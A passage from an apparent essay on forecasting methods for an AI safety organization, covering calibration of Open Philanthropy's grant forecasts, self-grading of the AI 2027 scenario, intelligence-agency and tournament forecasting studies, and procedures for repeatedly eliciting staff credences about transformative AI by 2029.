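| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The staff's forecasts closely matched outcomes except at the highest probabilities, where events they thought almost certain happened only slightly more than half the time. Prieto advised the typical forecaster to lower any forecast that felt almost certain, but noted that individuals differed a good deal.

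The good match deserves some caution because the person who made a forecast usually scored it as well. Investigators were often the only ones who knew what had happened, since they were the main contact with the people they had funded. They may have chosen events that were easy to predict or scored doubtful cases generously, perhaps without noticing. The 487 overdue forecasts are a separate problem because they are unlikely to be a random sample. Many belonged to active grants that might be renewed. If their average Brier score were 0.30, including them would raise the overall score to 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. Nothing suggests that they were this bad, but the published score doesn't rule it out.

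Prieto told his workshop audience that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions because they had little connection to decisions. Accuracy also did not seem to be improving. He was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it, because investigators both chose and scored their own questions. Outsiders could have helped, but the grants were confidential and the questions required a lot of background knowledge. He wondered whether investigators should make fewer predictions about single grants and more about broad questions of strategy.

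An organization worried about scenario capture needs to log strategic forecasts that test its view of AI. Open Philanthropy's published examples cover things like whether a grantee would open offices in two more European countries. These test an investigator's judgement of grantees, so someone with a badly mistaken view of AI could still do very well on them.

The practice appears to have survived, since Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about grant outcomes. On 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for forecasting work elsewhere, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. The 2022 figures seem to be the latest it has published on its own accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overdue forecasts were ever scored or whether resolution improved. GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities,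 has been more open. It publishes the forecasts attached to its grants and has put some of its predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to get outside feedback.

### How many forecasts a verdict needs

A short log can mislead in either direction. If only half of the events that staff forecast at 70% happen, the gap is 20 percentage points. Whether luck could plausibly explain that gap depends on the standard error, the typical amount by which a frequency varies by chance. With n independent forecasts and an observed frequency of one half, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / n.

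| Forecasts at 70% | Happened | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of so few if 70% was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.158 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.079 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

A perfectly calibrated team would do this badly on ten forecasts about one time in seven, so a manager who accused staff of overconfidence on that evidence would often be wrong. With 40 forecasts, luck is a poor explanation for doing this badly.

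Open Philanthropy had only eight scored forecasts above 90%. If each of those events had a 95% chance, the chance of five or fewer happening would be less than 1%, so the overconfidence was probably real, but its extent is very uncertain. The 90% interval for the true frequency runs from about 35% to 83%, using the method Open Philanthropy used for its chart.

These calculations assume that the events are independent, but events in AI forecasts seldom are. One unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen questions at once. If the errors on 40 questions have an average correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as eight independent questions. Having more people answer the same questions doesn't help much either. If all 30 staff of the invented organization forecast the same ten events, the log will have 300 entries but only ten outcomes.

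Ten questions a quarter would give the organization 40 outcomes in a year. It would need to spread the questions over different subjects, such as research ability, commercial use and government action, and pool the results, since few of the 40 forecasts will have the same probability. Even then, the staff should expect to wait a year or two before they can draw a first useful conclusion, and a good part of the period to 2029 will have passed by then.

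### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario with enough numerical predictions can serve as its own forecast log. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027 and tried to be as quantitative as possible. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median dates were somewhat later.

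They have since graded it themselves. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group behind the scenario asked how fast reality was moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means that a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. If events are broadly following the scenario, the forecaster stretches or compresses the rest of it to match. The overall pace was about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers seemed to be on schedule. Some of the comparisons were:

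| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario places the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group adjusted this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

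The 65% depends heavily on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group deserves credit for choosing the method that made its scenario look slower, but an organization grading itself should choose its method before anyone knows the results.

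Revised estimates of the past also affected the grade. The scenario estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, and the group later decided that this estimate was too high. Measured against the old starting point, progress looked very slow. In a reply published at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the pace of only 17% on this measure came mostly from this revision. On METR's measure of task length, applied to coding, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on its published graph, which contained an error.

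In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is hard to know how much of this was faster progress, because they had also changed the set of questions. They had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly, and skipped one about a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. Dropping stale questions is defensible, but it makes the two grades difficult to compare. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also reports clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario described.

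The three forecasters agreed on the pace of progress so far, but the grade did little to bring their forecasts closer together. Lifland and colleagues' median dates for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of the grade.

A larger revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%. All of them now thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers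 would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They published their model's failure alongside the new forecast, which a good log should require. But the new forecast relies mainly on METR's report about a single company, and METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times.

That month, the outside critic Ramez Naam used another measure and came to nearly the opposite view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on tasks their own researchers give to AI. He estimated that AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, and calculated that the original scenario overstated this length more than a hundredfold. As he acknowledges, the scenario's forecast was for METR-style test tasks, so the comparison casts more doubt on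 that measure than on the forecast. It still matters to anyone who wants to know when AI will do real research.

Grading their own predictions helped Kokotajlo and his colleagues find an error in their graph and a mistaken starting estimate. They published the predictions with the results, so anyone can check their working. But self-grading is much less useful as evidence that the scenario's account of the future is right. A scenario is a single path without probabilities for each step, so nobody can calculate its calibration. Nobody graded a slower scenario with equally specific predictions for 2025 alongside it, so we can't tell whether one would have matched events better or worse than 65%. The claims that matter most to AI safety are also the hardest to grade. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader pointed out that one can grade benchmark scores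 and revenue but not yet whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended.

The invented organization could avoid some of this by writing a second scenario, in which AI arrives in the 2040s, with forecasts for the same measures in 2027 and 2028. Someone outside the short-timeline programme would grade both sets of forecasts. If the two sets are nearly the same, the staff will know before any events occur that they can't use their questions to tell which future they are in.

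### Forecasts decades ahead

A good forecasting record over two years would be more reassuring if it predicted a good record over twenty, but there is little evidence on whether it does. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and tried to assess their accuracy. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from them.

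Many of the forecasts were too vague to mark as right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check after so long. To test a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers had to guess which of two conflicting sources to use, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

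Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so a 50% success rate could mean that they were well calibrated or badly overconfident. Few studies compared the forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were. Forecasters often had little reason to be careful, since the people who ran or funded even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the forecasts. Muehlhauser considered research on forecasting tournaments the best available, but most questions in the largest project had closed within six months. In 2023 he added a note that longer-range results from an earlier project had since appeared.

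Open Philanthropy's own log can't show how accurate long-range forecasts of transformative AI are. Prieto found that its longer forecasts were about as accurate as its shorter ones, but only 13% extended four or more years ahead. He suspected that investigators made long-range forecasts only where the outcome seemed reasonably predictable, and people forecasting the arrival of transformative AI can't be that selective.

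Near-term and long-term forecasting may also require different knowledge. A person can forecast next year's benchmark scores by extending a line on a chart but, as Ord said of METR's trend, even a line that continued perfectly would not show when AI will reach human level. A poor record on nearby signposts is a reason to distrust someone's confidence in the 2029 scenario, since their reasoning about it depends on those same events, while a good record modestly supports their view. If the same person gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050, colleagues have almost no scored evidence for judging that figure, and the person's accuracy about 2027 is not a reason to give it extra weight.

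## What scoring has shown in intelligence agencies and forecasting tournaments

Intelligence agencies and forecasting tournaments have scored far more forecasts than any AI safety organization. Most of the results concern average accuracy, but an organization worried about scenario capture wants to know specifically whether scoring would reveal a mistaken assumption shared by nearly all its staff.

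### Canada's Middle East and Africa analysts

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa analysts at the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior Canadian officials. He had them assign a probability to each forecast in the internal versions of their reports, so that "very unlikely" meant one chance in ten, and he began tracking whether the forecasts came true. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, recalls in the magazine Policy Options that he heard Barnes describe this at a meeting and offered to do the statistics.

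Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts had made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 cases that both of them marked. Split into miscalibration, resolution and outcome uncertainty, the Brier score was:

0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240 = 0.074

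Open Philanthropy's log scored 0.217. The Canadians were less well calibrated, with a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. But they were far better at telling which events would happen, with a resolution of 76% of the maximum compared with Open Philanthropy's 15%. They also had the advantage of having managers and other experts review their forecasts.

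The Canadians' miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. They were especially cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes found that a formula for pushing every forecast further from 50% would have cut the typical gap to about four points. They warned other agencies to study their own forecasts before using such a formula. The invented organization would do particularly badly to copy it, because it would turn a credence of 15% into 2% and cut the staff working on the 2029 scenario from 14 to three.

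The study offers little help in finding shared assumptions. Mandel and Barnes broke the results down by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but not by subject. The period includes the Arab uprisings of 2011, yet a reader can't tell whether the analysts had all assumed that the governments concerned would survive. If 15 of the 1,514 forecasts had each given a government a 90% chance of surviving, and all those governments had fallen, the overall Brier score would have been only 0.008 worse than if they had all survived.

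The scoring also left out explanations of events and conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, Y is likely". Together these made up 40% of the analysts' judgments. A mistaken assumption could easily go unscored, because an analyst may explain why a government is stable without ever forecasting that it will remain stable.

Mandel and Barnes then looked at forecasts that analysts had expressed only in words. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they examined 3,622 of these and found 1,609 (44%) too vague to score. The rest were again accurate and underconfident. Easy questions did not seem to explain the result, since the reports' most prominent judgments were as accurate as the others. But nobody can say how accurate the vague 44% would have been, and bad assumptions can easily survive in forecasts that are too vague to score.

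*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed all of this research, which continued for about a decade. It added that readers lose a good deal of accuracy when they interpret words like "likely" for themselves, and that most intelligence organizations still did not track how accurate their forecasts were.

### The CIA's forecasts of Soviet missile forces

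Scoring exposed a shared error in American forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, an evaluation the CIA completed in April 1989, found that every major estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize those forces.

The reviewers could see the error because they followed one kind of forecast for more than a decade and kept track of its direction.

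Finding the assumption behind the error is harder. One candidate comes from a chapter in *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, which argues that the estimates, with rare exceptions, did not recognize that Soviet intentions and weapons programmes might change in response to what the United States did. The estimates may also have overlooked what the Soviet Union could afford. Three years before the review, the CIA's own Office of Soviet Analysis tried to record a dissent from the 1986 estimate because the projected forces would have cost more than Mikhail Gorbachev could spend if he was serious about reviving the economy.

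The 1989 review came too late to be of much use, since the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The CIA had already reviewed its strategic estimates from 1966 to 1975 in 1976, but the overestimates continued for another ten years. American estimates in the 1960s had often been too low, and an agency that has been blamed for one kind of error may lean towards the other. Mandel and Barnes suggest that a regular scorecard could reduce this overcorrection.

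An organization planning around 2029 cannot wait fifteen years, but it could copy the method on a smaller scale by asking the same few questions about AI every six months and recording whether each answer was too high or too low.

### The American prediction market

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. People in such a market trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a share that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. This market used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it attracted an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

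Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market's forecasts with those in the agencies' usual analysis reports. They took 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's average error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the score for always answering 50%.

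The comparison made the market look good, but the calibration figures show a fault that it shared with the reports:

| Probability given | Reports: events that happened | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

If each forecast is taken as the midpoint of its range, the reports implied that about 43 of the 99 events would happen and the market implied about 35, but only 18 did. Thousands of people could trade on the market, yet its prices also overestimated how many would happen.

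Stastny and Lehner have no firm explanation for the poor calibration, though they suspect the questions were unusually hard. Another possibility is that the questions came from passages describing something that might go wrong, and that people overrate a danger once it has been described to them. If so, staff whose work is based on a scenario could overrate its dangers too. The figures can't distinguish this effect from people simply overlooking how rare such events are.

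The five readers also gave their own forecasts before and after reading each report. Of the changes that had a clear direction relative to the report, 153 were towards its view and 37 were away from it. Moving towards the report improved accuracy 72 times and reduced it 81 times, while moving away improved accuracy 32 times and reduced it five times. The 37 moves away are a small sample, but they suggest that experienced readers can learn from an analysis while rejecting its conclusion, as one would want staff to do when reading their own organization's scenario.

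It is doubtful that the market beat the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found that the readers' first forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. The readers became less accurate only when they tried to infer what a report implied. Their inferences were also strongly correlated with their own opinions, so the study may have measured five people's difficulty in interpreting the reports rather than the reports' accuracy. Mandel's objection does not apply to the market's own overestimates, because nobody had to infer the market's forecasts.

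The agencies never made much use of the market. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA, the agencies' research arm, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job. Funding ended in 2020. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market over its lifetime.

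### Training, teams and averages

IARPA also paid teams of researchers to compete at forecasting world events between 2010 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its main method was the prediction poll, in which people enter probabilities directly instead of trading. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, covers two years of the tournament, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events.

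Accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, so the people who did well were not merely lucky. They tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds. Training in probabilistic reasoning also helped. It taught people to look for common biases and start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. People who shared information and discussed their reasons in teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, in Pharmacy Times.

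The third part of the method was an algorithm that identified the best forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, and gave their predictions more weight. Samotin and colleagues report that the resulting forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's. A market's accuracy depends partly on its design. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which a market with prices set by a formula was more accurate than one where traders had to find someone to trade with.

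Training and teams are cheap enough for a small organization to try. Averaging is cheaper still, but it removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose every forecaster's answer is off by the same amount b, and each also has an independent personal error with standard deviation s. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of:

b² + s²/n

If b and s are both 0.2, one person's expected squared error is 0.08. Averaging the estimates of all 30 staff at the invented organization reduces this to 0.041. Hiring another 300 people who share the assumption could not reduce it below 0.04.

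Base rates could reduce the shared part, since they give a forecaster a starting point from outside the group's story. Team discussion could reduce it or add to it, depending on whether anybody on the team doubts the assumption. The tournament's published averages do not settle this. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024), a policy memo arguing for a new programme, says the organizers chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of their relevance to policy. Such questions are a sensible way to find out who forecasts well, but they may leave an agency's most important assumptions untested.

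The agencies circulated the project's training material, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the polls' forecasts in finished reports.

### Cautious forecasters and fast AI progress

Superforecasters could serve as an outside check on an AI safety organization's beliefs, because they have good records and no stake in its programme, but their record on AI is less reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other possible sources of catastrophe. Participants gave probabilities for disasters later in the century and answered questions about the next few years. In September 2025 the institute published an assessment of the near-term questions that had resolved.

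Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Four of the questions asked how AI systems would perform on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and whether one would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On average, the superforecasters gave about a 10% chance to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to Olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for it was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

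Under Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result favors the experts' view of that question over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one (8.6 divided by 2.3), but both groups forecast it badly. Someone who had said 30% in 2022 would have been closer to the truth than either group, yet a manager using either group as the standard would have thought that person was captured by a fast-progress scenario.

In this tournament, scoring does seem to have exposed a shared assumption that AI would improve more slowly than it did. The errors about AI all went in the same direction, as they had in the CIA's missile forecasts. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, however, the superforecasters and experts differed little in accuracy. The four AI questions are limited evidence, because the same advances in AI helped to settle all of them.

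The problem continued after that tournament. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark performance suggested that the median expert on its newer panel, which it surveys repeatedly, was substantially underestimating progress. These experts had already seen several years of rapid gains when they made their forecasts.

Cautious forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so an outside panel is not a neutral standard. If the invented organization's staff give its 2029 scenario 15% and a panel gives it 5%, the gap could reflect scenario capture among the staff or a habit of underestimating AI among the panel. The forecasters' error does not make the scenario likely, since benchmarks may be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

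The organization can get some evidence of bias in its forecasts by asking a few outsiders to answer the questions in its forecast log, scoring both groups on the same events, and comparing the direction of their errors. If the staff's forecasts are consistently too high and the outsiders' too low, managers will have a reason to distrust both, and some idea of how far to adjust each.

### Why agencies did not keep scoring

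Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the prediction market or the forecasting tournament. They asked each how to turn such projects into permanent programmes, and sorted the answers by the barrier they implied:

| Barrier | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Lack of knowledge about how accurate the platforms were | 48% |
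| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

These are informed opinions about causes from people with some connection to forecasting. The wording of the question may also have led them to name management problems more often than software problems. Still, the gap between the first three barriers and the last two is large, and the first three are easy to imagine in an organization of 30 people.

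Part of the bureaucratic politics was that no agency had the job of bringing new analytic methods to the whole intelligence community. Analysts also had little to gain professionally by using such methods, and some may have had something to lose. One interviewee thought mid-level officials feared a record of where they had been wrong, and another pointed out that the market gave everyone's view equal weight regardless of rank.

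In a small AI safety organization, a junior researcher will probably keep the log in their spare time, and the log will stop when they leave. Differences in rank may make scoring more awkward than in a large agency because everybody knows everybody. If a new research assistant outscores the head of the short-timeline programme two years running, the whole office will notice, and so might a funder. Managers could make the log part of somebody's job and start by circulating the group's results, while showing each person's score only to that person. They would still need to break the group's results down by subject.

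People who were not interested in the forecasts had more respectable reasons. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Others found the forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant, or wanted the reasoning behind the numbers, which neither programme collected systematically. A director of an AI safety organization may lack interest in a log full of benchmark scores for the same reasons.

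The invented organization has an answer to this because it uses a probability to divide its staff. With a leverage of five, it assigns about 17 people to the 2029 scenario at a credence of 20% and about 23 at 40%. Whoever writes a question for the log should therefore note which decision the answer could change, and by how much. If the director would keep 14 people on the scenario regardless of the log's results, staff have little reason to spend time on forecasts about it, and the director's refusal to change the number is itself worth discussing.

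The remaining barrier was that many analysts and officials did not know how well the platforms had done. One analyst said he had thought the market was a hobby for colleagues "who did not have an actual job". A small organization will have a similar problem until enough of its own questions have resolved. In the meantime, its managers could cite the Canadian results or the Good Judgment Project, but those mostly show that some people can forecast political events over months. If managers promise staff that the log will show when transformative AI will arrive, staff will lose interest when it doesn't. A more honest promise would be that the log will check particular beliefs about the next year or two.

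Many interviewees thought that one senior "champion" could overcome much of the resistance. In answer to a separate question, 60% said analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected people to treat such a rule as a formality. Both remedies are easier in an organization of 30, where the director can open the quarterly planning meeting with the log. But a practice that depends on one manager may end when that manager leaves the job, as Barnes's role in Canada suggests. In an AI safety organization, the most likely champion is a director who also chose the planning scenario, so someone else should write the questions that could count against that scenario.

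## Asking staff for their probabilities again

A forecast log can't settle the claim that matters most to the invented organization, because nobody can rule out transformative AI by the end of 2029 until that date has passed. Managers can still find out whether the staff's credence in it is moving. Re-elicitation means asking the same people the same probability question again at set intervals. A round could follow these steps:

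1. Fix the wording of the question and the rules for deciding the answer.
2. Ask for credence before anyone discusses plans.
3. Collect the answers privately.
4. Withhold each person's last answer until they have given a new one.
5. Record reasons.
6. Show everyone the spread of answers.
7. Discuss it.
8. Ask once more.

### Keeping the question the same

Rewording a question can change the answers more than a year of news does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom were asked about tasks and others about occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for machines that could take over every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date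 should be no later than the first. The two wordings produced dates 69 years apart, while the date for tasks had moved only 13 years, from 2060, since the previous year's survey, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

The researchers also gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Colleagues asked to count only cases caused by a failure to control AI gave 10%, even though the first question included those cases. The direction of the question also affected answers in AI Impacts' surveys. People given a year and asked for a probability tended to imply later dates than people given a probability and asked for a year.

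The invented organization should therefore choose one format and keep it. It also needs a rule for deciding whether transformative AI has arrived. It could name three outside judges and count the claim as true if two of them agree that AI has doubled the pace of scientific progress or changed civilization on a similar scale. The drawback is that staff must then forecast how the judges will decide as well as what AI will do.

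A rule of this kind caused a problem for the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and 49% will choose "moderate" would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance that "rapid" will be the most common choice. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, as a commenter noted under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

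A strict rule will sometimes exclude an event that people care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute was right to keep to its rule, because later answers would otherwise have been about a different event.

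Some questions do need better wording, for instance because a benchmark has become useless. The organization should then ask everybody both the old and new versions, in random order, for at least one round. A person's first answer will influence the second, but the comparison is more precise than if each version went to half the staff. If people's credences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 15 has a standard error of about 5.5 points, which is too large.

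### A private answer before any talk of plans

Staff should give their probability for the scenario before managers bring up budgets or projects, so that they answer without thinking about how much the scenario matters. This helps only partly, because people who work on the 2029 scenario every day already know the plan.

Forecasters who use models have the same problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the AI Futures Project's forecasters tried to choose their model's inputs without looking at the resulting dates. They admit that their existing views may still have subconsciously biased them, and that Lifland had looked at results from a simplified version before setting some of his inputs.

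Answering privately makes it harder for staff to copy a colleague or please the director, but they can still defer to views they already know. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI's boost to programming speed, measured as the increase over working without AI, doubles every five months. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied about three and a half months. He chose the longer figure partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring is sensible for someone who wants the best single estimate, but a manager needs to know about it before averaging the answers, so the form should ask whose estimates each person relied on.

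Complete anonymity would encourage candour, but nobody could follow individuals from one round to the next or ask about a careless answer. Signed answers make people accountable, but they may say what their manager wants to hear. A reasonable compromise is for one person outside the short-timeline programme to keep the names and show colleagues only unnamed answers. In an office of 30 people, that coordinator would also have to paraphrase the written reasons, because colleagues may recognize each other's style.

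The Forecasting Research Institute encourages careful answers by paying experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and offering prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. Accuracy prizes work best for questions that resolve soon, so for the 2029 question a small organization would have to reward well-argued reasons instead.

This form shows how one member of staff might answer in July 2027:

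| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Complete first** | **Credence.** How probable is it that transformative AI, as defined overleaf, arrives by 31 December 2029? Ignore how much it would matter. | 13% |
| | What are your main reasons? | No AI system has yet completed a three-month research project without correction. |
| | Whose estimates did you rely on? | Mostly my own, with some weight on a colleague's. |
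| **B. Open after submitting A** | In April you answered 14%. What explains any difference? | Three more months have passed without it. |
| **C. Open after submitting B** | **Leverage.** How many times as much good does our work do if the claim is true? | 5 |
| | **Decision weight.** What share of our effort should go to this scenario? | 43% |

The coordinator can check the last figure, since 0.13 × 5 divided by (0.13 × 5 + 0.87) is 43%. If someone writes 43% in both the credence and the decision-weight boxes, the coordinator can ask whether they meant to. The separate boxes won't help if someone's credence has already risen because the scenario seems important.

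The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* makes a similar separation. Panellists forecast outcomes assuming slow AI progress and again assuming rapid progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 in the slow case and 500,000 in the rapid one. An expert can give both figures without thinking rapid progress is likely.

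### Withholding the last answer

People who can see that they said 15% last time may write 15% again. Two experiments suggest that a fresh estimate adds information. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people factual questions (such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States), then asked without warning for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what another person's guess would have added when the second guess came immediately, and about a third when it came three weeks later.

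In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make people's second guesses more independent of their first. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. Some then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging their two answers reduced the error by about 4%, while averaging barely helped people who simply answered twice. Averaging one person's answer with another's reduced the error by about 7%.

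Averaging a person's two estimates doesn't remove a bias that affects both, just as averaging across people doesn't remove a bias they share. The experiments used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of transformative AI. The organization shouldn't average this year's credence with last year's, because the evidence has changed since then.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues examined more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament for *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020). The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first judgement or make rare, large revisions. This could be a reason to show staff their last answer, since it is hard to make a small adjustment to an answer they can't see. But the study does not show that telling people to make smaller changes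 would make them more accurate. Frequent updaters also looked at more information and were more open-minded, and those who made small changes were more accurate largely because their initial forecasts were better.

The form uses both findings by hiding the old answer in part A and revealing it in part B. A person who wrote 25% in July and then sees their 14% from April can say whether something changed their mind or they had forgotten their earlier reasoning. The coordinator should keep both the original 25% and any correction.

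Independent answers will also vary randomly. If each answer has a random error of 5 percentage points, the difference between two of the same person's answers has a typical error of about 7 points. For the change in the average of 30 people, the typical error is only about 1.3 points. A manager should therefore give little weight to one person's move from 15% to 22%, but chance would be very unlikely to produce the same move in the average.

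### Reasons, spread and discussion

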